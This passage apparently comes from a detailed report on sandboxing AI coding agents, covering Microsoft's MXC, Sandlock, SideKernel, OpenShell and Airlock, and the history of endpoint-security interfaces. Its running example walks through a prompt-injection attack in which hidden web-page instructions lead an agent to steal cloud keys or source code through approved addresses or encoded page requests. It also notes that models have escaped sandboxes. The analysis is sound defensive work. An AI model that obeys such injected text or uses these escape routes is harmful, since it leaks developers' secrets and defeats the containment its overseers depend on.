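| Bubblewrap (Linux) | Namespaces | Stable |
| LXC (Linux) | Fuller Linux container | Stable |
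| Seatbelt (macOS) | Apple's sandbox rules | Experimental |
| Isolation session (Windows) | Separate Windows account | Experimental |
| WSL container (Windows) | Linux container in a small virtual machine | Experimental |
| Windows Sandbox | Disposable Windows virtual machine | Experimental |
| NanVix and Hyperlight | Very small virtual machines | Experimental |

The "stable" label did not mean that MXC was secure. Microsoft warned in June that nobody should treat any MXC profile as a security boundary, and that some policies its tools generated were too permissive. On Windows, MXC could not yet block a particular path inside a permitted folder. The documentation also listed filtering by network host as unsupported on Windows, although Holmwood found code for it.

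By October, more options were ready. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) reports that Microsoft listed process containers for Windows 11, macOS and Linux, along with Windows sessions and WSL containers. The very small virtual machines were still experimental, and the report is unclear on whether session isolation was too. On Windows, process containers require Windows 11 24H2 or later.

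General availability means that Microsoft promises to support MXC, but the company's description of what MXC enforces is not an independent test. CodeReport Global recommends that developers check the actual file and network restrictions on every system they support. It also repeats Microsoft's warning that MXC's audit mode, which is for diagnosing problems, turns off the sandbox's protection.

The unfinished virtual machines matter because process containers share the kernel with everything else on the computer, so a serious kernel bug could let an agent escape. Microsoft cited research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, and proposed small virtual machines for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code. In the meantime, Microsoft sells Windows 365 for Agents, which runs an agent on a separate Windows computer in its cloud.

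### How employers attach identity and policy

Microsoft wants employers to manage MXC through services that many already use. Entra manages accounts and sign-ins, and Intune manages settings on company devices. In a session container, the agent can have a local identity or one from Entra, and Windows records its activity under that identity. Holmwood found that, for an Entra identity, MXC passes a short-lived sign-in token to Windows without storing it. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes tagging a coding agent's processes to distinguish them from the user's, because the agent usually runs in the user's own session.

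*MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) illustrates why this distinction is useful. An employer may block company email on a laptop that does not meet the employer's security rules. The user could then ask an agent to fetch the messages, which might get around the block. If the email service can identify the agent, the employer can write rules for the agent too.

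These management features arrived later than the containers. In October Microsoft was promising the Entra and Intune controls "soon". Nair reports that by 20 November containment policies in Intune were in private preview, and only for process isolation. Administrators in the preview can apply a policy to all known agents that support MXC or to particular ones. They can block a folder, make it read-only or allow changes to it.

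The Intune settings determine how Windows responds when a compatible agent asks for a container, but they do not put every program that uses a language model into one. Nair treats unwanted agents as a separate problem, for which employers need other security controls. Microsoft's Agent 365 service is supposed to help find agents on company computers, starting with OpenClaw.

### Who adopted MXC

*Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) lists Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenClaw, Replit and Nvidia's OpenShell among the products that supported MXC in October. Microsoft expected Claude Code, Perplexity, Manus and others to follow.

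Codex is the most informative name on the list because OpenAI had rejected Microsoft's earlier isolation tools and built its own sandbox for Windows. Its support suggests that MXC comes closer than those tools to what a coding agent needs. But an agent that supports MXC might run all its work in a container or only some commands, and it might do so only after the user changes a setting. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, for example, used process isolation in June to restrict the code it generated and ran.

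Millward also reports that agents using MXC will be able to explain that a permission is missing and, where the product supports it, ask a user or administrator for access. This helps when a policy is too strict, but each request also gives a manipulated agent a chance to get an exception.

### Is the operating system the only layer that can set system-wide limits?

Apple has claimed in a legal filing that only the operating system can impose limits across a whole device. Microsoft makes a related case for MXC, arguing that containment, identity and management have to be built into the operating system, according to the summary in InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026).

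The claim is largely true for programs running directly on a computer. Every local program, whoever made it, has to go through the kernel to open a file. The kernel can also apply a restriction to every child process, including ones the agent's developer did not anticipate. By contrast, Claude Code's sandbox cannot restrict Codex, and neither product's sandbox can restrict an unknown agent that a user downloads.

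The operating system is the natural place for general limits on a laptop's files and processes, but other layers can also impose broad limits on virtual machines and networks. A hypervisor can restrict an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, as it does in Cowork. An employer's network equipment can block a destination for every computer in an office without help from their operating systems, but the block no longer works when a laptop connects from somewhere else.

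The claim also leaves open who should choose the limits. Linux applies Landlock rules that any developer can write, and an employer using Intune writes rules for Microsoft's software to enforce. Even if only one company can enforce a restriction, others may be entitled to set it. The operating-system maker still has power, because it decides which mechanisms outsiders can use and for how long, as Apple did when it deprecated sandbox-exec.

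Operating systems don't apply every limit they could. MXC containers apply only when a developer uses them. On Windows, macOS and Linux, an agent that never requests a container usually has all the access of the person who started it.

Even a perfectly enforced limit has gaps, because a contained command may be able to use another program to act for it. If a sandbox lets a command contact Docker's background service, for example, the command may be able to open a forbidden file through Docker. The kernel then checks Docker's permissions, because Docker is making the request. A service that was already running doesn't inherit the agent's restrictions the way child processes do, so the sandbox has to block access to such services as well.

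The kernel also has little information about purpose. It can record that a process opened a file and then connected to an address, but not what the user asked for. Encryption usually hides the contents of the connection. If a company allows uploads to a storage service, a wanted backup and a stolen file may go to the same address and look almost identical. The Cowork leak worked this way. The operating system could only allow both uploads or refuse both. Telling them apart requires information about the account receiving the file, which the storage service has, or about the user's request, which the agent's maker may have.

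Finally, a laptop's operating system cannot control what happens on other computers. Codex cloud and Claude Code on the web run on their vendors' servers, so nothing on the user's laptop restricts them. Local agents use remote services too. As CodeReport Global points out, a sandbox can block a connection to GitHub, but it cannot set whether a signed-in agent is allowed to delete a project there. GitHub has to enforce that rule. An Entra identity may help with services that recognise it, but those services must still check what the agent is allowed to do. Microsoft can offer a more complete system than a kernel alone because it also runs Entra and many of the services that use it.

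### The hidden instructions meet MXC

Suppose the developer in the running example uses a Windows laptop, and the coding agent runs its shell commands in an MXC process container. The policy lets those commands change the project folder, read the development tools and contact the server that supplies the new library.

The agent reads the web page and follows the hidden instructions. It runs a command to open the cloud key file in the developer's personal folder, but Windows blocks it because the policy does not include that folder. This is better than the usual result in Claude Code's or Codex's own sandbox, where commands can read most files. The difference comes mainly from the policy. If the agent's developer had written an MXC policy that made the whole personal folder readable, the command would have obtained the keys.

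A built-in file-reading tool that runs outside the container, like Claude Code's, could still open the file. Running the whole agent in an isolated session would prevent this, because the agent's separate account can't access the developer's personal folder unless someone shares it.

If the agent obtains the keys, a contained command still cannot send them to the attacker's server, because the network policy does not allow that address. The main agent program might be able to send them if it runs outside the container. The attacker could also use an approved address. If the policy allowed GitHub, for example, the attacker could instruct the agent to upload the keys to a public project there, which would produce an ordinary encrypted connection to an approved service.

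The library may be malicious too. Any installation program it runs during the update is a child of the contained command, so Windows applies the same restrictions to it. But when the developer opens a normal terminal and tests the updated program, the new library runs with the developer's full access, including to the cloud keys.

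## Containment supplied by independent tools

An independent tool can put the same boundary and rules around Claude Code, Codex and any other agent on a machine, even if their developers haven't adopted a system like MXC. The tools differ mainly in where they enforce the rules: in the kernel the agent already uses, at the edge of a small virtual machine, in a gateway that carries the agent's traffic, or behind a barrier in the processor.

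### Sandlock: a wrapper around kernel features

The lightest tools mostly switch on restrictions that the kernel already offers. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux program that runs a command under Landlock and seccomp without an administrator's help. Neither feature can limit a command to chosen websites, so Sandlock adds a supervisor, a separate process that decides how to handle certain system calls.

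When a command tries to connect to a restricted address, the kernel pauses it and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy against the allowed list and makes the connection itself. If the supervisor instead let the kernel make the connection, the kernel would reread the address from the command's memory, where another part of the command could have changed it after the check. Sandlock also looks up each hostname only once, at the start, so an attacker cannot later point an approved name at a different machine.

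The kernel enforces rules that do not depend on such details, such as which folders a command may read, without involving the supervisor. This keeps overhead low. On Wang and Zheng's workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup time, while Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command. The database program Redis handled requests as fast in Sandlock as it did without a sandbox. A round trip through the supervisor added about 35 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a call to a language model takes.

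A developer can also split a job into stages with different permissions. For example, a stage with no network access might read an untrusted web page and pass its results to a stage that has network access but never sees the page. But a hijacked stage can still influence the next one through those results, and the developer has to find a split that lets each stage do its work.

Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and refuses to run on anything older. That is safer than Claude Code's default of running commands anyway.

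Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on ten cases, such as reading a forbidden folder and contacting an unlisted host, and it handled them all correctly. These tests show that the rules work as written, but they don't show that the rules would stop a determined attacker. Sandlock also depends on a sound kernel, and Wang and Zheng recommend small virtual machines instead for running hostile code from many customers on one machine.

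### SideKernel: a small virtual machine

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a microVM, a virtual machine with a stripped-down kernel, for running Claude Code on a Mac. An agent that took over the microVM's Linux kernel would still have to break through the virtualisation software to reach the rest of the computer.

Prasakis wanted SideKernel to be a sandbox that people would keep using, and accepted some risks for it. SideKernel automatically shares the folder the user starts it from, and the agent can change or destroy anything there. The agent needs the user's approval to access other files. If a program in the sandbox starts a web server, SideKernel makes it available on the Mac without asking, so a malicious agent could offer a harmful service. Claude's login details normally stay in a proxy on the Mac, outside the agent's reach.

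SideKernel's network switch cuts off all outside traffic except to Anthropic's servers, which Claude needs. Cowork leaked files through the same kind of exception. Prasakis did not test whether an attacker could use SideKernel's exception to receive files.

The evaluation compared SideKernel with four other microVM tools on 23 ease-of-use features. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the other three had 12. Docker Sandboxes controlled network access better because it could list the sites an agent had contacted and allow individual addresses. Prasakis designed the tests, built one of the competitors and scored the results, though the criteria were fixed in advance. The comparison did not measure speed or resistance to attack, and SideKernel has had no formal security review. Because it runs Linux, SideKernel also cannot test native Mac applications.

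### How many people use a separate sandbox

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of those users, 26 (38%) currently used an isolation environment for their agents, seven had stopped and 35 had never used one.

The sample is small and unusual. Prasakis recruited from personal professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and fellow students at Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis therefore expects the real adoption rate to be lower than 38%.

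The survey may also have missed some sandboxes. Seven of the 35 people who had "never used" one said their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. Adding them to the 26 gives 33 of 68, still just under half. Others may have used a sandbox without realising it, since 26 respondents used Codex, which turns its sandbox on by default. The survey is therefore better evidence that most respondents had not added a separate sandbox than that their agents ran without one.

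Of the 35 non-users, 21 had never considered a sandbox, 11 did not know of a good one, and only four had looked into it and found it too hard. People who had used one complained most often about setting up their tools again, getting network connections to work and sharing files. Better design might keep more of these users, but an optional tool cannot protect people who never think of installing it. Model vendors and operating-system makers have an advantage here because they can turn containment on for all their users.

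### OpenShell: a gateway for the agent's traffic

OpenShell is Nvidia's open-source system for containing agents. It uses Landlock and seccomp, as Sandlock does, but a company can also manage many agents centrally with it. The current design handles a request to an outside service as follows:

1. A user creates the agent through the gateway, OpenShell's management program, and supplies a policy and any credentials the agent will need.
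2. The gateway starts a sandbox for the agent and a separate supervisor. A network rule blocks every route out of the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor.
3. Inside the sandbox, a small program called the broker starts the agent. Landlock limits the files it can open, and seccomp intercepts its attempts to use the network.
4. When the agent tries to contact a service, the broker forwards the request to the supervisor.
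5. The supervisor checks the destination against the policy. For web traffic that it has been set up to inspect, it can also check what kind of request the agent is making.
6. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor adds the real credential, opens the connection and passes the data along.

The check in step 5 covers more than the address. According to Nvidia, the supervisor can let an agent read from a service but block it from writing there. Red Hat, which is working with Nvidia on OpenShell, says rules can also apply to individual programs, so the agent might be able to reach GitHub while a script it downloaded cannot. OpenShell identifies each program by a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents.

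As in Claude Code on the web, the agent never holds the real credential. But it can still misuse the credential on any service where the policy lets the supervisor add it.

The supervisor used to run inside each sandbox, next to the agent it was restricting, according to Nvidia's May 2026 documentation, *How OpenShell Works*. According to the same document, network rules and credentials can change while an agent is running, but changing the file rules means creating a new sandbox. If the supervisor cannot fetch new settings, it keeps the last ones that worked, so the agent stays contained during an outage, although a new restriction might arrive late.

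OpenShell also has a policy prover, which checks proposed rules against an outer limit set by an administrator, for example that no agent may write to the company's production systems. The prover uses formal logic either to establish that the resulting permissions stay within the limit or to find a specific action that would exceed it. This is more reliable than asking a tired person to read a configuration file. The prover covers only the permissions it models, and the administrator still has to choose a sensible limit.

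The supervisor is an attractive target for attackers because it handles real credentials and has to decrypt encrypted web requests to inspect them. A company that installs such a gateway has to trust its supplier more than if it installed a tool that only blocks files. Red Hat still described OpenShell as an early-stage project in July 2026.

### When layers fail together

Red Hat tested OpenShell that month alongside its own product for running each container in a small virtual machine. Its engineers set up the same coding agent with OpenShell alone, with the virtual machine alone and with both, then tried two attacks on each setup. One was a command that sent secrets to an outside server. The other exploited a real kernel bug to corrupt data that containers on the same machine share.

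| Attack | OpenShell only | Virtual machine only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets out | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Kernel exploit | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |

The virtual machine did not protect the secrets because it did not filter network traffic. OpenShell did not stop the kernel exploit because its protections, including the supervisor, depended on the same kernel as the agent. Red Hat sells the platform on which it combined the two products, and it chose one attack to suit each of them. Still, the result illustrates why it matters more that layers fail for different reasons than how many there are.

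Suppose each of two layers misses 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 5% of 5% of attacks, or 0.25%, get past both.

Now suppose that a shared weakness, such as a kernel bug, defeats both layers in 2% of attacks, or 200 of the 10,000. Each layer still misses 500 in total, so it misses 300 of the other 9,800, or about 3.1%. If those failures are independent, both layers miss about nine more attacks. The total is 209, or about 2.1%, which is more than eight times the earlier figure.

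Improving the layers separately would hardly help. If each missed 3% of attacks instead of 5%, with the shared weakness unchanged, 201 attacks would still get through. Removing the shared weakness would help far more. The example also understates the risk because it assumes a random mix of attacks, whereas an attacker who found the shared weakness would use it every time.

A bad policy can be a shared weakness too. If the policy allows uploads to GitHub, every layer that follows it will let an agent upload a stolen file there.

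### Airlock: a supervisor behind a hardware barrier

Capable models have escaped from ordinary virtual machines in tests. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that an agent will take complete control of its virtual machine and that the host computer may be hostile. In its design, the agent runs in one confidential virtual machine, and OpenShell's supervisor and gateway run in another. The processor protects the memory of these machines even from the host's operating system and hypervisor.

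1. When the two machines start, firmware (low-level software that controls the hardware) checks that each contains the expected software. It gives them an area of memory that only they share, and stops the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host.
2. When the agent opens a file, the request goes through the shared memory, because the files are actually on the supervisor's machine. That machine checks the request against the file policy and returns the data or an error.
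3. When the agent tries to open a network connection, the supervisor receives the request the same way and checks it against the network policy.
4. Before a new encrypted web connection opens, the supervisor's machine records it in a log outside the computer. Microsoft's Azure cloud runs this log, which accepts new entries but never changes old ones.
5. The supervisor adds any credential the request needs and connects through its own network card.

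An agent that controls its own kernel can forge requests, but a supervisor on another machine still checks them. The agent's machine has no usable disk or network card of its own. If an attacker took over the supervisor's machine too, the policy would no longer hold, but the log would keep almost everything recorded before the break-in.

To measure the slowdown, Abdollahi and colleagues gave the OpenClaw agent 12 tasks and ran each six times with Airlock and six times with ordinary OpenShell. The average task took 7% longer with Airlock, 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7. Work on the computer itself took 33% longer, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. The connection between the two machines carried 51–70% less data per second than a connection inside one machine, so large transfers slowed more. Turning on the outside log added another 4% to the average task time, mainly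 because each new web connection had to wait about a quarter of a second for its log entry.

These figures are estimates. No commercial processor with the necessary Arm feature was available, so the researchers used a cheap development board and emulated the protection in software. They expect real hardware to be faster. They did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

Airlock's trusted computing base includes the processor, the firmware and everything on the supervisor's machine, which runs a full Linux kernel. Anderson requires that people be able to verify the whole mechanism, and this one is still far too large for that. But the agent has fewer ways to attack it than if the agent were running directly on the kernel it was attacking. A hostile agent and host might still pass some information through the timing of their activity.

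### The vendor hosts the reasoning, the customer runs the commands

The agents discussed so far mostly run on the customer's computer or on the vendor's servers. In a third arrangement, the vendor hosts the model and the loop that decides what to do next, while the customer hosts the environment where the resulting commands run.

Red Hat demonstrated this with Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents. A small program on the customer's side, called a worker, repeatedly checks with Anthropic for work. For each session, it creates an OpenShell sandbox, runs Claude's commands there and removes the sandbox afterwards. The worker passes the sandbox a key for that environment but not the customer's main Anthropic key. Red Hat got this working on a single computer and on a cluster of servers, but presented it as an early validation, not a finished product.

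The split gives the customer control of the enforcement, the network rules and the record of what the commands did. If Anthropic's loop made a mistake or an attacker manipulated it, the customer's sandbox would still apply. But the model needs the results of its commands to continue, so whatever a command prints goes back to Anthropic. To keep a file from Anthropic, a customer must therefore prevent the agent from reading it.

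Red Hat distinguishes this from a simpler design, in which the customer sandboxes only the code the agent writes and gives the agent itself full access to credentials. Red Hat considers the simpler design a reasonable start but recommends replacing it for agents that can reach production systems, because the agent itself remains exposed. For laptops that hold real credentials, it recommends sandboxing the whole agent.

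OpenAI is also moving towards the split arrangement. When it announced that it would buy the company Ona, it said that agents would be able to work inside a customer's own cloud while OpenAI supplied the intelligence and coordination. Red Hat's demonstration put another supplier's sandbox around Claude's commands, whereas OpenAI will own the software on both sides. Owning the servers gives a customer less independence if the model vendor also writes the program that guards them.

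### How independent the tools are

None of these tools controls everything it depends on.

| Tool | What it relies on | Who controls that |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Landlock and seccomp | Linux kernel developers |
| SideKernel | The Mac's virtualisation framework | Apple |
| OpenShell on Linux | Landlock, seccomp and a container or virtual-machine system | Linux kernel developers and the system's supplier |
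| OpenShell on Windows | MXC | Microsoft |
| Airlock | Special processor features and modified firmware | Arm and chip makers |

Microsoft said in June 2026 that Nvidia was bringing OpenShell to Windows on top of MXC. Nvidia could still write a better policy than Microsoft's, but Microsoft's software would enforce it. Prasakis lists three independent tools that use Seatbelt on the Mac: nono, Fence and Agent Safehouse. They are as exposed to Apple's decisions as Claude Code and Codex are.

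Airlock requires less trust in the operating system but more in the chip maker. Abdollahi and colleagues had to change Arm's firmware, and they say supporting Intel and AMD processors would require those companies' cooperation. Four of the eight researchers work for Microsoft, which also runs the log in their design.

Independence from the model vendor is easier to achieve. A customer can use Sandlock or OpenShell with several vendors' agents and keep its policy and logs when it changes agents. This kind of independence is probably more useful to most customers, because it protects them from a vendor that misjudges its own product.

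But a supplier can lose that independence if it is sold. Ona provided secure cloud environments that limited agents' credentials and recorded their actions. Its customers included the oldest bank in the United States and a large European drug company. According to *Ona is joining OpenAI*, by Landgraf, a founder of Ona, OpenAI announced the purchase on 11 June 2026 and completed it on 10 August. Landgraf had not been thinking of selling three months before the announcement, so customers had little chance to plan for it. Those who wanted containment from a company that did not make models now buy it from OpenAI.

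Baseten acquired Blaxel, another agent-sandbox company, in September. Dina (2026), in *Baseten acquires AI agent sandbox startup Blaxel*, reports that Blaxel will keep running and that Baseten will build on its technology. Baseten mainly runs AI models for other companies, so this sale creates less of a conflict than Ona's.

At least one supplier has raised money instead of selling itself. Kahn (2026), in *Daytona, a startup building the ‘agentic cloud,’ valued at $1 billion*, reports that Daytona, which also supplies sandboxes for agents, raised $60 million from investors in October. Two purchases and one investment are too few to establish a trend, but they show that customers need to ask what happens to their policies and logs if the supplier is sold.

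Suppliers can also close their code or stop maintaining it. Daytona moved its code into private repositories in June, according to Prasakis, so outsiders can no longer inspect new versions. VibeBox, a free microVM tool, received its last update 11 days after its first, and Prasakis could not get it to work on either of two Macs. An open-source licence lets others continue an abandoned project, but someone has to be willing to do it.

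### The dependency update behind a gateway

Suppose the developer in the running example puts the whole coding agent in an OpenShell sandbox on the laptop. The file policy covers the project folder and the development tools. The network policy allows connections to the model's servers, the library's website and the server that supplies the new version. It also lets the agent read from GitHub but not write to it.

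The agent reads the library's web page and follows the hidden instructions. It tries to open the cloud key file with a shell command, and Landlock blocks the attempt because the file is outside the permitted folders. The agent's built-in file tool would fail too, because it also runs inside the sandbox.

If the project's tests need access to the developer's cloud account, the agent has only a placeholder for the key, and the supervisor substitutes the real key when the agent contacts the cloud service. If the agent tried to send the placeholder to the attacker, the supervisor would refuse the connection because the attacker's server is not on the list. Even if the placeholder got out some other way, it would be useless to the attacker.

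The attacker could tell the agent to upload the project's source code to a public page on GitHub instead. In the MXC example, this upload could go through, but here the supervisor detects that it is an attempt to write and blocks it.

An attacker who controls the library's website could still obtain the source code. The hidden instructions could tell the agent to request another page on that site and include pieces of the code in the page's address, so the site would receive them as part of an ordinary page request. A rule that allowed the agent to read only the release notes would stop this, but the developer would have to know in advance which pages the agent needed.

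The update may also need a download from a server that is not on the allowed list. The supervisor blocks the connection, the update fails and the developer has to decide whether to add the address. The policy prover can check that the new rule stays within the limits already set, but it cannot establish that the server is trustworthy.

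## Who may monitor and block: endpoint-security interfaces

Many employers already run endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, such as CrowdStrike's Falcon and Microsoft Defender, on their laptops. These products record activity across the whole computer and block what looks like an attack. Unlike Sandlock or OpenShell, an EDR product does not have to start the agent itself, so it could restrict an agent that an employee downloaded without telling anyone. But it can observe and stop only what the operating system allows. Microsoft and the security companies have argued about those limits for twenty years, and suppliers of agent containment will probably have the same argument.

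### Why security software needs special access

text/plain's *Defensive Technology* (2025) describes security software as sensors and throttles that threat intelligence controls. A sensor reports that something is happening, and a throttle stops it. An ordinary program cannot do either job for the whole computer, because the kernel keeps processes apart. It also has little protection against malware that tries to shut it down.

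For a long time, the usual solution was a driver, which is code that a supplier adds to the kernel. The security company Sophos uses several in its Windows product. One starts early in the boot process and prevents Windows from loading drivers that Sophos has blocked. Another handles files and passes events to a Sophos service outside the kernel. A driver can observe almost everything, but no layer with higher privileges exists to contain its errors. A driver that reads the wrong memory can crash the whole computer.

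Alternatively, the operating-system maker can write the kernel part and give security products an interface to it. The products then run in user mode, the restricted processor mode that ordinary programs use. If a product crashes, the rest of the computer keeps working. But the product receives only the events that the operating-system maker chose to report, and the maker also decides which suppliers may connect.

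If an interface reports only that a command has read the cloud key file, the report reaches the product after the command already has the keys. To prevent the theft, the kernel has to get a decision from the product, or apply rules the product has supplied, before it opens the file.

Windows has included the Windows Filtering Platform, an interface that lets software observe and block network traffic, since Vista. A user-mode program can use it to block an address or an application, but inspecting traffic inside Windows's network code requires a driver.

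### Patch protection and the Vista complaints

In the early 2000s, many antivirus products changed the kernel itself as well as adding a driver. The kernel keeps a table of addresses for the code that handles each system call. A product would replace the address for opening a file with that of its own code, which inspected every request before passing it on. This put the product roughly where Anderson wanted a reference monitor. But malware used the same technique to hide its files, and products that altered the kernel in conflicting ways could crash the computer.

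Microsoft stopped this on 64-bit Windows in 2005 with kernel patch protection (PatchGuard), which checks the table and other important parts of the kernel at unpredictable times and halts the computer if it finds a change. Security companies could still put drivers in the kernel and use the interfaces Microsoft documented for them, but they could no longer rewrite Microsoft's code.

The complaints grew as Microsoft prepared to release Vista. According to the technology newsletter Stratechery, Symantec led the public criticism, and security companies also spoke to European competition officials. Geeks to Go's *Microsoft opens Vista code to security firms*, a copy of a 2006 news story, reports that McAfee and Symantec accused Microsoft of locking down Vista to help its own new security product, Windows Live OneCare. Neither company had taken legal action at that point.

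Microsoft responded by releasing interfaces that let other companies' products replace Windows's security alerts with their own. Steve Ballmer, then its chief executive, thought this would satisfy the EU's 2004 antitrust decision. But alerts were only part of the dispute, and Microsoft did not supply kernel interfaces designed to work alongside patch protection until Vista's first service pack in 2008.

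Patch protection was a sensible security measure, but it also disabled techniques that Microsoft's competitors had spent years developing. Its effect on them was harder to accept because Microsoft was entering their market at the time.

### What Microsoft promised in 2009

On 16 December 2009, Microsoft (2009) gave the European Commission a written undertaking about how other companies' products could work with its own. Most of it covers file formats, web standards and servers, but in paragraph 42 Microsoft promised that the Windows programming interfaces "called on by Microsoft Security Software Products" would be "documented and available for use by third-party security software products". It would publish the documentation "unless open publication would create security risks", in which case it would give security vendors access under a free licence, on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory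 terms".

In a statement that October, Microsoft (2009) had said that this commitment responded to feedback from security vendors.

Paragraph 42 of the undertaking requires Microsoft to let competitors use the same interfaces as its own security products. The word "kernel" does not appear in the undertaking. Microsoft had to share interfaces inside the kernel only while its own products used them. If it moved those products to interfaces outside the kernel, it would have to share those instead.

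The undertaking was Microsoft's own promise, made without admitting wrongdoing, though some news reports, including one in Computer Weekly, later called it a Commission ruling. *The EU and Microsoft Settle Browser Issue* (Webster, 2009) quoted a comment that described the commitments as unilateral and added that competitors could sue if they could afford to. The Commission said it would monitor the effect on the market, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Beefs Up Interoperability Agreements* (2009). Microsoft could end the undertaking after ten years if it gave a year's notice.

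Equal access to interfaces did not end the disputes. The Russian security company Kaspersky complained to Russia's competition authority in 2016, and to the European Commission and Germany's cartel office in 2017. It accused Microsoft of disabling other companies' antivirus programs during upgrades to Windows 10 and turning on Defender in their place. It also objected that vendors had only days to test their products against the final version of a Windows update. These complaints were about the advantage Microsoft had from controlling the upgrade, the default settings and the release schedule, not about which events a product could observe.

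In August 2017 Microsoft agreed to give antivirus vendors more time before each Windows release and to let them show customers their own renewal notices. Kaspersky then said it would withdraw its complaints, so the European Commission never ruled on them.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Falcon customers a faulty data file describing activity that Falcon should look for. The file used 21 values, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. When Falcon's driver tried to read the missing value, it read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike checked such files with a program before release, but a bug in that program let this one through.

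CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many computers could not download the correction because the driver loaded early in each restart and crashed them again. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. Customers could delay new versions of Falcon itself but not these data files, so the faulty one went out without a gradual release.

Microsoft estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, puts the losses at more than $5 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone.

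A Microsoft spokesperson blamed the 2009 undertaking for the global IT outage, saying the company "cannot legally wall off its operating system in the same way Apple does" (Brussels Signal, *Microsoft blames EU for global IT outage*, 2024). The Internet Governance Project's *Mandated interoperability cybersecurity* (2024) similarly argues that public policy contributed to the outage by requiring interoperability.

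According to Table.Media's *Microsoft mishap* (2024), a Commission spokesperson rejected this, saying that the outage did not appear to have been limited to the EU and that Microsoft had raised no security concerns with the Commission before or after the outage.

Microsoft's claim is partly right. It would have broken its undertaking if it had closed the kernel to CrowdStrike while Defender kept using the same interfaces. But the undertaking left Microsoft free to build a good interface outside the kernel and move every product to it, including Defender. Microsoft had also been free to end the undertaking since December 2019. The harder obstacle was probably practical. Security companies would have fought any replacement that detected fewer attacks, as they had fought over Vista, and Microsoft would have had to rebuild Defender too.

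### Moving security products out of the kernel

Microsoft met security companies that September to discuss the outage. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) emphasises that the meeting was not for making decisions. But customers and governments were also pressing for change. David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, recalls in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* that they wanted an alternative to kernel mode. Dozens of vendors sent Microsoft specifications for what they would need, some of them hundreds of pages long.

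The first new requirements dealt with how vendors release updates. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires members of the company's programme for antivirus vendors to send out updates gradually and monitor the effects. This may prevent as much damage as moving code out of the kernel. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of customers first, it could have stopped after the first crashes.

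The interface took longer, with Microsoft giving some vendors a private preview of the Windows endpoint security platform in July 2025 and releasing it for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), the first release covers files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager, which tracks things like open processes. Security products using the platform run in user mode and can block events as well as receive reports of them.

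*WESP* (DbgMan, 2026), a pseudonymous researcher's study of the code, describes the kernel part as a driver that Microsoft wrote in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The driver reports 45 types of event but contains no threat detection. Security companies' products upload the rules, and Microsoft's driver tests events against them and enforces them. A rule can stop a process from starting, block a change to the registry, make a file request fail or reduce one process's access to another.

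The design also limits who can take part. DbgMan found that Windows checks whether the product's security credentials contain a particular claim and whether it runs as a protected process, which Windows shields from tampering by other programs. Sophos explains that a product needs protected antimalware status to register as a computer's antivirus, and vendors get that status through Microsoft. A small company that sells agent containment but no antivirus may struggle to qualify.

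Mistakes can still cause harm in user mode. A bad rule could block something Windows needs to start, so Microsoft included a way to recover. A bug in Microsoft's driver could also simultaneously affect every product that uses it.

Most products had not made the change by December 2026. Sophos and Bitdefender planned their first releases for the end of the year, CrowdStrike and ESET for early 2027, and SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI for the first half of 2027. Microsoft expected a preview version of Defender in the first quarter. Even then, some kernel code will stay. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu describes the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" Falcon already has, which suggests CrowdStrike does not intend to give up its driver soon.

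Microsoft still competes with the companies that depend on this interface. In CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates*, John Snyder, who runs a company that sells Microsoft products, says customers may have less need for other EDR products if Microsoft's are powerful enough. That result would be fair if Defender won on quality, but less fair if Defender had access to information its competitors could not get.

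### Apple's entitlement and Linux's open hooks

Apple moved other companies' security code out of the Mac's kernel earlier. In 2019 it began phasing out kernel extensions, which add such code to the kernel, and introduced the Endpoint Security framework for security products. The 2020 version of macOS stopped loading many older extensions by default. On Macs with Apple's own processors, users now have to restart in recovery mode and reduce the security settings before installing a kernel extension.

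A product using Endpoint Security subscribes to specific types of event. Some are notifications that something has happened, and others are requests to authorise an action, such as starting a program or opening a file. The kernel holds each authorisation request and sends the product a message with a deadline, and the product replies to allow or deny the request. If it misses the deadline, macOS shuts it down. A separate framework handles network filtering.

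Developers need an entitlement to distribute such a product, which is a permission in the app's signature that Apple chooses whether to grant. The user or employer then has to approve the product on each Mac. Apple has less reason than Microsoft to turn away a competitor, because it does not sell a business EDR product of its own. But security companies still depend on Apple to fix faults in macOS. A bug in macOS Ventura, released in October 2022, removed the disk access that many security products needed, and their developers had to wait for Apple to fix it.

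On Linux, anyone with administrator rights can install a monitor. One way is to use eBPF to load a small program into the running kernel and attach it to chosen events. The kernel first checks that the program will finish and will not access forbidden memory. Linux security modules provide hooks that the kernel calls before sensitive operations, such as opening a file. Since 2020, eBPF programs have been able to attach to these hooks and refuse an operation, although not every distribution enables this.

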